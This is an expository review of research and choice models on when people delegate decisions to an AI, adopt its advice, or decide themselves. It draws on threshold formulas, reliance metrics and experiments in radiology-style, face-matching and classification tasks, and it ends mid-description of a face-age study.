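# Modelling how people choose between delegating a decision to an AI and deciding themselves

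## The choice between delegating and deciding, and how it is observed

When an AI system can make or suggest a decision, the person responsible has to choose how much of the decision to leave to the AI. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study this choice by running experiments in which participants can hand cases to an AI or take its advice. From the results they build choice models, which give the probability that a person will hand over a given case, accept the AI's suggestion or decide alone.

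A radiologist who can use an AI to read a chest X-ray has three options. She can let the AI file the report without looking at its finding, she can compare its finding with what she sees in the image and then sign it or overrule it, or she can leave the AI switched off and read the scan herself. Delegation means letting the AI decide or act without first seeing its output. Adoption means accepting a suggestion after seeing it, and rejection, or overriding, means deciding against it. Her unaided decision is the one she makes without the AI, or would have made without it. In many experiments, researchers never observe what a person would have decided without the AI.

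Delegation and adoption can look the same from outside, since in both cases the AI's answer ends up in the report. But the radiologist makes the two choices with different information. To delegate sensibly, she needs a fair idea of how often she and the AI are each right on scans like this one. Once she has seen the AI's finding, she can check whether there is a shadow where the AI has marked one. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *AI, Take the Wheel* and note that few studies have recorded both choices in the same people, as theirs did in a trivia tournament. Most of what researchers know about delegation therefore comes from different experiments, with different participants, than what they know about adoption, and a model fitted to one choice may not predict the other.

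### Who holds the choice

In the radiologist's case the person chooses. A neighbouring field of machine learning, "learning to defer", gives the choice to the AI. Madras and colleagues (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the version that takes the decisions of a human expert into account. Such a system has a predictor, which answers cases, and a deferral function, which settles for each case whether the predictor's answer stands or the case goes to a person. Developers train it on a cost function that puts a price on the predictor's errors, on the expert's errors and usually on the expert's time. If every error costs 1 and consulting the expert costs *c*, the system should pass on a case *x* whenever

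P(expert wrong | *x*) + *c* < P(AI wrong | *x*).

In a hospital, the AI would report some scans itself and send the radiologist those where she outperforms it by enough to justify her time. The value of her time can vary. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats experts as a limited resource, so how much is lost by sending them another case depends on the state of the system.

The radiologist has no delegation decision to make in this arrangement. She reads the cases she is sent, and the developer needs to know how accurate she is, not how willing she is to hand work over. Reversing a deferral function also cannot produce a model of human delegation. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, reports classification experiments with delegation in each direction. People and the AI together could outperform the AI alone, but only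 when the AI delegated to the people. People choose which cases to delegate differently from a well-trained deferral function, so their choices need a separate model.

### What the experiments can and cannot show

The most direct way to observe delegation is to hide the AI's output and let people choose, for each case, whether to solve it themselves or hand it over. Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave participants this choice and varied what participants knew about the AI and the task. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts worked for incentives and could delegate each prediction task. The choice is unambiguous because the participant either delegates the case or keeps it. However, this design does not record how participants would have decided the cases they delegated. The experimenter therefore cannot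 tell whether delegating a case improved or worsened the result, unless the same people, or similar ones, also solve such cases alone. The cases people keep are a poor substitute because people probably keep the ones they find easy.

Some delegation studies have each participant make the delegation decision only once, without learning how it turned out. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point to this limitation in well-known 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err. Such experiments can show a general reluctance to use an algorithm, but not whether people would give it the cases it is good at and keep the rest. Other studies use surveys to ask people what they would delegate in an imagined situation, rather than observing them delegate. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration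 through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) warns that these stated preferences may not match what people do in a live task.

Experiments on adoption usually have people decide first and see the advice afterwards. Researchers took this design from work on advice between humans, where it is called the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. The participant reads a profile of a person, makes a yes-or-no prediction about them and rates their own confidence on a seven-point scale. The AI's prediction then appears with an explanation, and the participant has to identify the features the AI highlighted, to show that they read it. Finally, they predict and rate their confidence again.

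Asking people for an answer before and after they see the AI's advice shows how much the advice influenced them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the common measures. The switch fraction is how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 110 gives the advice a weight of 0.25. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the first answer also lets researchers work out how well an ideal combination of the person's information and the AI's would have done, and compare the actual result with that.

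When the first answer already agrees with the advice, though, there is nothing to change, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred in such cases. The radiologist who saw a tumour, and then saw that the AI had found one too, may have relied heavily on the AI or ignored it. Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour that the experiment is meant to measure, because it makes people think the case through before they see any advice. Steyvers and Kumar find mixed evidence on this, with some studies showing a gain in accuracy and others showing no difference.

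Many real tools show the AI's recommendation together with the case, and some experiments do the same. These experiments are closer to ordinary use, but they don't record the person's unaided decision. If the person's final answer matches the AI's, they may have followed the recommendation or reached the same answer on their own.

Recording only final answers can make people seem to follow an AI's advice far more than they do. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 participants in one condition judged whether two photographs showed the same man, and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted their first answer. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. First answers matched the still unseen prediction in 89.38% of the cases where the AI was right and 25.58% of those where it was wrong, or about 85% of all cases.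 In the remaining 15%, participants switched to the AI's answer 43.58% of the time. About 91% of final answers therefore agreed with the AI, but only about 7 percentage points of that came from participants switching after they saw its prediction.

One remedy is to have the same people also work without the AI. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) had 60 participants classify distorted images of everyday objects, in alternating blocks with and without AI advice on the screen. The blocks without advice showed how skilled each person was and how hard each image was, which allowed a statistical model to infer what a person would probably have answered unaided. As a check, another 75 participants decided first and saw the advice afterwards. With three AIs of increasing accuracy, people who saw the advice from the start got 57%, 62% and 68% of the images right;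 people who decided first got 56%, 61% and 65%. The inferred tendency to switch to the AI followed the same pattern as the switching observed directly in the second group. These similarities support combining results from both designs, although the participants were sorting pictures of chairs and dogs and learned the right answer after every trial. In work such as radiology, people may wait months for the right answer or never learn it.

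Advice on request falls between these designs. In another of the experiments by Kokje and colleagues, 80 participants could call up the AI's prediction with a keypress, and they did so on 26.51% of trials. They agreed with advice they had asked for more often than with advice that appeared by default, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Asking for advice is also a choice, and the person still has to decide what to do with the advice.

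### Trust, reliance and the counting of errors

All of these experiments measure reliance, meaning how often a person delegates to the AI or adopts its suggestions. Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and notes that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it. The radiologist might distrust the AI but sign its findings anyway because forty scans are waiting, or she might think highly of it and still read every scan herself. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a weak substitute for a record of choices. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should, and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily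 reveal this.

The amount of reliance also doesn't show whether people relied on the AI appropriately, which depends on when the AI was right. Overreliance means adopting wrong suggestions, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for all four possible outcomes: correct and wrong suggestions, each either adopted or rejected. Participants judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high, with help from an AI that was right on 75% of the cars. The table gives the results for the 60 people who saw only the AI's overall verdict, as percentages of all their decisions.

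| | Person adopts the suggestion | Person rejects the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion is correct** | Correct adoption: 50.8% | Underreliance: 24.2% |
| **Suggestion is wrong** | Overreliance: 14.1% | Correct rejection: 10.9% |

Underreliance made up a larger share of all decisions than overreliance (24.2% against 14.1%) because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, which gave participants three times as many chances to reject a correct suggestion. Within each row, overreliance had the higher rate, as participants followed about 56% of the wrong suggestions and rejected about 32% of the correct ones. Both measures are valid. A manager can use the share of all decisions to see where the errors come from, while a psychologist can use the rate within a row to see how people respond to that kind of suggestion. Comparing one measure from one study with the other measure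 from another study is misleading.

A second difficulty with these numbers is that Mishra and colleagues showed the advice from the start, so "adopts" in the table means "agrees with". In a task with two possible answers, a person tossing a coin would agree with the AI half the time. The participants agreed in about 65% of cases, and without their unaided decisions we can't tell how much of that agreement the AI caused.

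Researchers have responded by tightening the definitions. Raees and Papangelis call the simple table the traditional view, and found it in 10 of their 22 studies. Another 10 used a stricter scheme that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, which counts only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switched to the AI's answer when they had been wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they kept their answer when they had been right and the AI was wrong. Ideally, both would be 1. The published percentages from the face-matching experiment give rates of about 0.59 and 0.84 respectively, so people were better at keeping their correct answers than at giving up their wrong ones.

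How a study defines following wrong advice can reverse its result. When Kokje and colleagues showed the advice from the start, 2.12% of all decisions went along with a wrong prediction. When people decided first, the total was higher, at 2.82%. In 0.9% of decisions, people saw wrong advice and gave in to it. In the other 1.92%, their first answer already matched the wrong prediction, so no warning appeared and the error stood. Deciding first looks like a large improvement only if these cases are left out. The 2.12% must itself include some people who would have made the same mistake alone, so it is fairer to compare it with 2.82%.

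Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked participants to decide before seeing the AI's advice and 4 showed the advice from the start, with some using both designs. The most common measure was the accuracy of the final decision, used in 16 studies. Thirteen studies reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance. Participants in 20 of the studies were lay people or crowd workers, so there is little evidence about radiologists.

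These schemes leave out delegation, because every view of reliance in the review assumes that the person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. Someone who delegates a case sees no advice that they could have recognised as wrong. If the radiologist delegates a type of scan that the AI reads correctly 95% of the time and she reads correctly 90% of the time, her choice is sound even when the AI misreads a particular scan. Judging delegation requires comparing how well the AI and the person do on cases of that type, which again requires the person's unaided decisions.

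## The expected-utility model of accepting or solving

The simplest choice model assumes that people compare their own chance of being right on a case with the AI's, and also count the effort of deciding alone. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) expressed this comparison as a formula. It gives exactly how accurate the AI must be before a person should accept its answers instead of solving cases themselves, and this threshold can be well below the person's own accuracy.

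### The threshold for accepting

In the model, an AI shows a recommendation and its confidence in it. The person either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the case herself. A correct final decision earns 1 and an error costs β, however she reached it. Accepting takes no effort. Solving costs λ, which stands for time and concentration, and she pays it whether or not her answer turns out to be right. She is right with probability *a* on every case she solves, and the recommendation is right with probability *p*. The expected utility of each option is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

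Accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)β = (1 + β)*p* − β

Solve: *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ = (1 + β)*a* − β − λ

She should accept when the first value is at least as large as the second. The −β cancels, and dividing by 1 + β leaves

*p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β).

If solving took no effort, she would accept whenever the AI was at least as likely to be right as she was. Effort lowers the probability of being right that she requires of the AI by λ/(1 + β). The denominator is the difference between the payoffs for being right and being wrong, so effort matters less when more depends on the decision.

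Bansal and colleagues consider a case in which *a* = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5. This could be a radiologist who never misreads a scan, but for whom the effort of each reading offsets half the value of a correct report. Reading the scan herself always yields a utility of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Accepting the answer of an AI that is right 75% of the time yields an expected utility of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so her threshold is 0.75. She can therefore rationally accept an AI that errs one time in four, even though she never errs herself. If the penalty for an error were 5 instead of 1, her threshold would rise to about 0.92. If she were right only 80% of the time, with the original penalty and effort, it would fall to 0.55.

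This rule takes into account how likely the AI is to be right, but not what it recommends. The same formula therefore covers both delegation, where *p* is the AI's accuracy on scans of this type, and adoption, where *p* is its confidence on this scan. It leaves out any comparison of the AI's finding with the image.

Someone who follows the threshold will still adopt some wrong suggestions, which an experimenter will record as overreliance. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) gives an example in which accepting is the best available choice and the AI's answer is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%. If a partly right answer counts as half an error, measured overreliance is still 0.15. A record of adopted errors therefore doesn't distinguish a careless user from one who has weighed the effort sensibly.

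### Effort and stakes in experiments

If the model is roughly right, people should adopt fewer wrong suggestions when checking is easier or when more money is at stake. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested both predictions in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance (following the AI's wrong suggestions) was higher in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the AI's proposed path reduced it in hard mazes, where tracing a marked path is much less work than finding one, but made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes. People followed wrong suggestions more often when the AI's path appeared as a written list of steps ("left, left, up") than when it was highlighted. Raising the pay for each correct maze from $0.01 to $0.50 also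 reduced overreliance. When the path changed colour wherever it went through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion.

These results are all in the direction the threshold implies. They also suggest that people follow wrong advice partly because checking it isn't worth the effort, not only because they trust the AI too much.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, locate the problem in the usual way of rewarding people, under which a correct answer earns the same whether the person worked it out or took it from the AI. They propose a bonus *b* for each correct decision that a person makes independently. In the notation above, the threshold becomes

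*p* ≥ *a* + (*ba* − λ)/(1 + β).

A bonus of λ/*a* cancels the effort term. For the radiologist in the example, this bonus is 0.5, and with it she would accept only an AI at least as accurate as she is.

To test the idea, Holstein and colleagues had 180 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants had five minutes for 30 photographs, so solving one left less time for the others. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. They could accept the answer or move to a second screen, which didn't show it, and choose a category themselves. One group of 60 received no bonus. Another received a fixed bonus for every photograph they solved correctly, and a third received a larger bonus only where the AI's confidence was below 50%. In every group, participants could earn at most £1.80 from correct answers.

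| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay for a correct answer** | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| **Bonus for solving it oneself** | None | 3p | 6p, if AI confidence is low |
| **AI answers accepted** | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| **Accuracy** | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| **Photographs completed** | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| **Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer** | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

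Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance, but accuracy barely changed. Holstein and colleagues report that the one-point gain from the targeted bonus is statistically significant when participants whose results could be measured more precisely are given more weight. But the gain is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people in each group an ordinary comparison would not distinguish it from chance. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Accuracy multiplied by the number of photographs completed comes to roughly 16.3 correct answers per person without a bonus, 17.0 with the fixed bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. The targeted bonus did best on the ten photographs where people tend to outperform the AI, with accuracy rising from 49.9% to 57.3%.

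The fixed bonus shows how hard it is to quantify effort. Holstein and colleagues set it so that accepting everything and solving everything would pay the same, assuming that solving a photograph takes 20 seconds. Participants in that group solved about 23 photographs in five minutes, or one every 13 seconds. They were faster than assumed partly because many chose to solve and then entered the answer the AI had just shown them. Some of these matches must be honest agreement, but several participants said they copied the AI's answer to collect the bonus.

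### Checking, and how much to check

In the maze studies, participants could also check the AI's path without solving the whole maze, an option the accept-or-solve model lacks. Biswas adds this option to the model. The utility of checking is the value of the AI's correct answers, plus the value of the wrong answers that the person catches and corrects, minus the disutility of checking.

Suppose the radiologist can also check the AI's answer. The check takes effort *v* and always reveals whether the AI is right, and she reads the scan in full only when it is wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, her expected payoff from checking is 1 − *v* − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 − *v*. Accepting and solving each have an expected payoff of 0.5, so checking is better than either if *v* is less than 0.375, which is three quarters of the effort of a full reading. A model without this option will misdescribe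 any task in which spotting a wrong answer is easier than finding the right one.

People can also choose how thoroughly to check the AI's advice. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) analyses a person who sees the advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. In its example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may have one of three conditions. Treatment is worth 3 for the 10% of patients with a severe condition, 1 for the 30% with a mild one, and −3 for the remaining 60%, whom it harms. Without an AI, the doctor orders tests. Her decisions are then worth 0.364 on average, and the tests cost 0.244, leaving 0.120.

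An AI then identifies every severe case perfectly, and the doctor treats those patients at once. For everyone else, treatment now looks worse than no treatment and further tests are no longer worth their cost, so she sends them home. Because she spends nothing on tests, her net payoff rises from 0.120 to 0.300. But the quality of her decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.300, even though she neither misunderstands the AI nor trusts it too much. Her decisions are worse because patients with the mild condition no longer get a treatment that would have helped some of them.

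Chen and colleagues prove that advice can never lower the average quality of decisions in this way when there are only two possible conditions. This seems to contradict the radiologist's example, in which a perfect reader accepts an imperfect AI on a yes-or-no question. The two models make different assumptions about effort. In Chen and colleagues' model, the effort of getting information depends on how much uncertainty it removes, so someone who is already 80% sure because of the AI needs less effort to become certain. In Bansal and colleagues' model, solving takes the same effort whatever the AI has shown. Fixed effort fits a scan that the radiologist must read from beginning to end, while variable effort fits a case where the AI's finding shows her where to look.

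### When weighing advice costs time

Bansal and colleagues assume that looking at a recommendation costs nothing. An older argument starts from the opposite assumption. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, a paper that dates from the late 1980s despite its later online posting, consider a person who is right 60% of the time alone and has a computer aid that is right 70% of the time. Because the aid is fallible, the person considers each piece of advice before deciding whether to take it. She accepts half of it, without being able to tell good advice from bad. On the other half she has to solve the problem in whatever time is left, and her accuracy drops to 40%. Overall she is right with probability

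0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55.

She would have done better to ignore the aid (0.60) and even better to accept all of its advice (0.70). With these numbers, she has to accept at least two thirds of the advice to match her unaided accuracy. Under the threshold rule, she should never reject the advice, because her own accuracy is only 40% once she has spent time on it, compared with 70% for the aid.

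Careful users may accept advice selectively. If the person accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, her accuracy rises to 0.66, which is better than working alone but worse than the 0.70 she would get by accepting everything. To exceed 0.70, she would have to accept more than about 78% of the correct advice and reject more than about 78% of the wrong advice. Lehner and colleagues doubt that most users can do this, since the weaker problem solver would have to judge the stronger one before doing any work on the problem.

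They find that it is better to decide whether to delegate before seeing the aid's answer. Suppose a person can correctly predict 70% of the time whether she would solve a given problem, and the prediction takes no time. She works alone on the problems she expects to solve and takes the aid's answer on the rest. Her accuracy is then 0.742, higher than either she or the aid could reach alone. In this example, delegating based on moderate self-knowledge works better than adopting advice based on a moderate ability to judge it.

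The 40% is an assumption, and the paradox disappears if reading the advice takes little time or helps the person solve the problem. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) partly supports the argument with an online fact-checking experiment. People who saw the AI's estimate of whether a statement was true were more accurate than people who worked without it. But accuracy was highest when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Showing people the AI's estimates on those remaining cases added almost nothing.

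### Training an AI for the team's payoff

If people accept only confident recommendations, the AI's accuracy on the other cases doesn't matter, because people solve those themselves. Bansal and colleagues concluded that developers should train an AI to maximize the payoff that it and the person achieve together, even if the AI becomes less accurate overall. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) similarly shows that a less accurate AI can be the better partner if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time and solving a case takes no effort. An AI that is right 80% of the time on every case is no use to her. A second AI is always right on half the cases and right 50% of the time on the rest, and it reports high confidence only on the first half. Its overall accuracy is 75%, but she can reach 95% by accepting its confident answers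 and solving the other cases herself.

To test their proposal, Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers in two ways. The usual method rewards a classifier for giving a high probability to the right answer. Their alternative maximised the team's expected utility, assuming that the user follows the threshold rule with *a* = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5. They trained two kinds of classifier on each of two artificial and four real datasets. Two of the real datasets covered credit, one covered reoffending and one covered deaths in hospital.

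The new method raised expected utility in 10 of the 12 comparisons and lowered the classifier's accuracy in 11. But Bansal and colleagues also calculated the payoffs a user following the rule would actually have received, counting 1 for each correct decision, −1 for each error and 0.5 for each case solved. By this measure, the new method made the team worse off in 9 of the 12 comparisons, including all 8 on real data.

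They attribute this to a familiar problem in machine learning, where improving the quantity a classifier is trained on doesn't always improve the measure that matters. Their definition of expected utility is part of the explanation. Suppose a recommendation has 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Accepting it earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, more than the 0.5 from solving. The training formula instead uses the probability the classifier gave to the true answer, which is 0.8 when it is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. That probability averages 0.68, which gives a score of 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. The formula therefore ranks accepting below solving, even though accepting earns more.

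One of the credit datasets shows the effect. With the ordinary classifier, a user would have received 0.575 per case, compared with 0.5 for solving everything. The new method produced a classifier that was never confident, so the user would have solved every case and received 0.5. Yet the value of the training formula improved from 0.487 to 0.500.

The most accurate AI is not always the best partner. On one artificial dataset, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3% while the actual payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. Bansal and colleagues searched exhaustively for the simple classifiers with the highest actual payoff and found improvements on four of six small datasets, but the improvements on real data were below 0.01. These experiments therefore give little reason to expect large gains from training an AI other than the most accurate one. They also involved no human participants,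 so the gains depend on people following the threshold rule.

### When errors made with an AI cost more

The model applies the same penalty β to an error whether the person made it alone or accepted it from the AI. But a hospital may find it much harder to defend a missed cancer if the radiologist would have found it without the AI. Suppose she is right 90% of the time and λ is 0.5. If β stays at 1 for her own errors but rises to 3 for errors she accepts from the AI, her threshold for accepting rises from 0.65 to 0.825.

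Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, apply this idea to the managers and clinicians who decide whether to use an AI at all. In their example, using the AI more than doubles the value of the diagnoses, from 0.18 to 0.40 per case. But in 1% of cases, the clinician misses a cancer she would have found alone. Lehner and Yeo assign each such error an additional loss of 30 and an 80% chance that a review will reveal it. A cancer found thanks to the AI brings an additional benefit of 5, but there is only a 1% chance that anyone will notice the AI's role. After these adjustments, using the AI is worth 0.152 to the hospital, less than the 0.18 without it. The hospital therefore has a rational reason not to use the AI, even though patients would be better off with it.

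They then simulated several policies for using the AI:

- **Accept every AI reading.** Diagnoses improved, but the hospital was worse off than without the AI.
- **Accept every confident AI reading and leave the rest to the clinician.** Diagnoses improved further when the AI and the clinician tended to make different errors. The hospital's losses grew too, because more of the errors were ones the clinician would have avoided.
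- **Accept only confident findings of cancer.** The AI could no longer dismiss a cancer that the clinician would have caught, and both patients and the hospital gained.
- **Also show the AI's explanations on the remaining cases.** Diagnoses improved again, but wrong explanations persuaded some clinicians to change correct readings, which brought back the costly errors. The hospital came out ahead only when Lehner and Yeo halved the cost of such an error.
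- **Have the clinician read first and consult the AI only when unsure.** Both sides gained, again with the halved cost, though the clinician had to read every scan.

The simulation shows that an AI can be worth using under one policy and not under another, even when its accuracy stays the same. Lehner and Yeo chose the values of its 42 adjustable settings for illustration, so it can't show how often hospitals face this conflict.

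### How well the assumptions hold

The threshold rule requires people to know *p* and *a*. Bansal and colleagues assume that the AI's stated confidence is accurate and that the person is equally good at every case. People often misjudge both accuracies, and even someone who knew her average accuracy could go wrong, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, a radiologist who is right 90% of the time overall has a threshold of 0.65, so she reads a scan herself when the AI is only 60% confident. If she is also right only 60% of the time on scans like that one, her threshold for it should be 0.35, and reading it herself takes effort without making a correct answer more likely.

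The rule also assumes that people compare the two options rationally. Agarwal and colleagues gave their fact-checkers accurate probabilities, which removes much of the uncertainty about *p*. When the AI was confident, the fact-checkers would have been right more often if they had followed it. The effort term can't explain why they didn't, because it makes accepting more attractive. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the error mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. Participants did put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the model implies, but this made little difference to the quality of their judgements. Reduced effort may matter more in other settings. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), which includes a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, starts from a model in which a better AI can produce worse joint results because people stop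 paying attention. People may also distort the probabilities they see, and they rarely switch from always solving to always accepting at one exact point.

Finally, the model gives no value to making the decision oneself. Someone who likes to stay in control values solving a case apart from the chance of being right, which offsets part of the effort. In the formula, this has the same effect as a smaller λ. If the value of control exceeds the effort, λ becomes negative and she will keep cases that the AI is more likely to get right. An experimenter can infer only the net value of λ from her choices, and has to vary either the effort or the value of control while holding the other fixed to separate the two.

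## Beliefs about the AI's accuracy and one's own

To apply the threshold rule, people must estimate both the AI's accuracy and their own. If a radiologist thinks the AI reads 70% of scans correctly when it reads 90% correctly, she will keep scans that she should hand over, even if she compares the two accuracies carefully.

### Learning how accurate an AI is

A person can estimate an AI's accuracy by watching how often it is right, using Bayes' rule to work out how far each observation should move the estimate. Suppose the radiologist starts out thinking that the AI has a 60% chance of reading a scan correctly, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already watched it read ten scans and get six right. Her estimate should rise to 7/11, or 64%, if the AI reads the next scan correctly, and fall to 6/11, or 55%, if it misreads the scan. If she instead watches it read ten new scans and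 get only three right, her estimate should fall to 9/20, or 45%. If she had held her starting belief as firmly as if it came from a hundred scans, the same ten scans would have lowered her estimate only to 57%.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compares people with this standard in a preregistered experiment with 240 participants and 7,200 trials. Each participant worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks, with ten trials of each. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. Either way, they then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time and their own ability to do the task.

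Applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how firm the starting belief is. At the start of each task, the researchers therefore asked participants how they would estimate the AI's accuracy if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 60% and replies "64%" and "55%" holds a belief as firm as one based on about ten observations. From these replies, the researchers calculated how much each person's estimate should change after each trial and compared this with how much it did change.

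People updated their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have (a slope of 0.52, where 1 would be perfect updating). Psychologists call this conservatism. At this rate, the radiologist who should have dropped from 60% to 45% would drop only to about 52%.

The slope of 0.52 comes from 3,430 updates for which the replies to the hypothetical questions passed a strict consistency check. Looser checks allowed up to 6,560 updates and gave slopes between 0.47 and 0.49, so the choice of check makes little difference. But two positions on a slider are a rough measure of how firmly someone holds a belief, and random error in the calculated Bayesian step makes the estimated slope smaller than the true one. People may therefore be somewhat less conservative than the result suggests.

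### From estimates to delegation

Biswas and colleagues then estimated how the two beliefs affect the odds of delegating, meaning the probability that a person delegates divided by the probability that they don't. The coefficient was 1.92 for belief in the AI's accuracy and −1.54 for self-confidence, each for a change across the whole scale from 0 to 100%. A more ordinary increase of ten points multiplies the odds by e^0.192, or 1.21, for belief in the AI's accuracy and by e^−0.154, or 0.86, for self-confidence. A participant who was equally likely to delegate or not would therefore delegate 55% of the time if she rated the AI ten points higher, and 46% of the time if she rated herself that much higher.

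Under the threshold rule, only the difference between the two probabilities matters, so their coefficients should be equal in size and opposite in sign. The results are compatible with this. Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI matter more than self-confidence, but the gap between 1.92 and 1.54 is weak evidence for that because each coefficient has a standard error of more than 0.3.

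The rule also predicts a sudden switch from keeping cases to delegating them, but this prediction fits poorly. If one participant gives the AI an 80% chance of being right and herself 50%, and another gives the reverse, the first participant's odds of delegating are only 2.8 times the second's. If the first delegates 63% of the time, the second still delegates 37% of the time. People often act against estimates they have just given. One reason may be that participants rated their confidence after the previous trial, so the rating could not reflect how hard the next item was.

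At the same stated belief about the AI, the odds of delegating also varied by task. Compared with grammar, they were 2.2 times as high for trip planning and 3.2 times as high for picture questions. Effort could explain part of this, since planning a trip takes longer than checking a sentence. But the comparison doesn't hold self-confidence constant, so people may have felt less able to plan trips or answer picture questions themselves.

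### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

People may use the same chatbot for different tasks, such as correcting an essay and planning a holiday. In the same experiment, participants who rated the AI's accuracy ten points higher than others did at the end of one task rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues take this as evidence that people carry some of their beliefs about the AI over to a new task.

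That comparison is between different people, though, and some people are optimistic about AI whatever the task. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the carryover fell to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. But this test tends to underestimate carryover because it has only two observations per person.

The order of the tasks gives cleaner evidence because the researchers randomized it. People who had just seen the AI get 90% of the picture questions right began the next task with estimates of its accuracy about five points higher than people who had just seen it get 30% of the grammar questions right. This carryover is small, and it may not be a mistake, since a system that does one task well is often good at others.

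Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether this kind of spillover changes what people delegate. Their 611 participants played a farmer predicting how much water two invented crops need. They received a simple rule for one crop, which made them fairly accurate, and had to work out a rule for the other from experience. They could delegate the predictions for either crop to an AI. The AI either made the best possible predictions for both crops or made systematic errors on one.

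The AI's errors on one crop affected how often participants delegated the other. When the AI made errors on the hard crop, participants delegated the easy crop less often, although the AI was as good at it as before. When the AI made errors on the easy crop, they tended to delegate the hard crop more often. Participants therefore violated the independence axiom of decision theory, which, applied to delegation, requires people to judge each crop separately.

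A general loss of trust in the AI could explain the drop but not the rise. Perhaps people want to divide the work with the AI, so when it fails at the crop they can manage themselves, they see it as the specialist for the other. Whatever the reason, a choice model for an AI with several functions can't assume that people's willingness to delegate a task depends only on how well the AI does that task.

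Participants were somewhat more likely to delegate the hard crop when predictions were usually off by a little than when they were occasionally off by a lot. Erlei and colleagues suggest that this happened because people feel less sure of themselves when perfect predictions are extremely rare.

### When the AI contradicts a confident person

In both of these experiments, participants could learn from experience how good the AI was, but people often have to judge advice without ever finding out whether it was right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studied this situation. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here whatever produces the AI's advice.) The researchers showed 377 participants 160 faces each and asked for the probability that the person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's judgement, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under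 21", and could revise their answer. The researchers told half of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time and gave the other half no information about it. Neither group received feedback.

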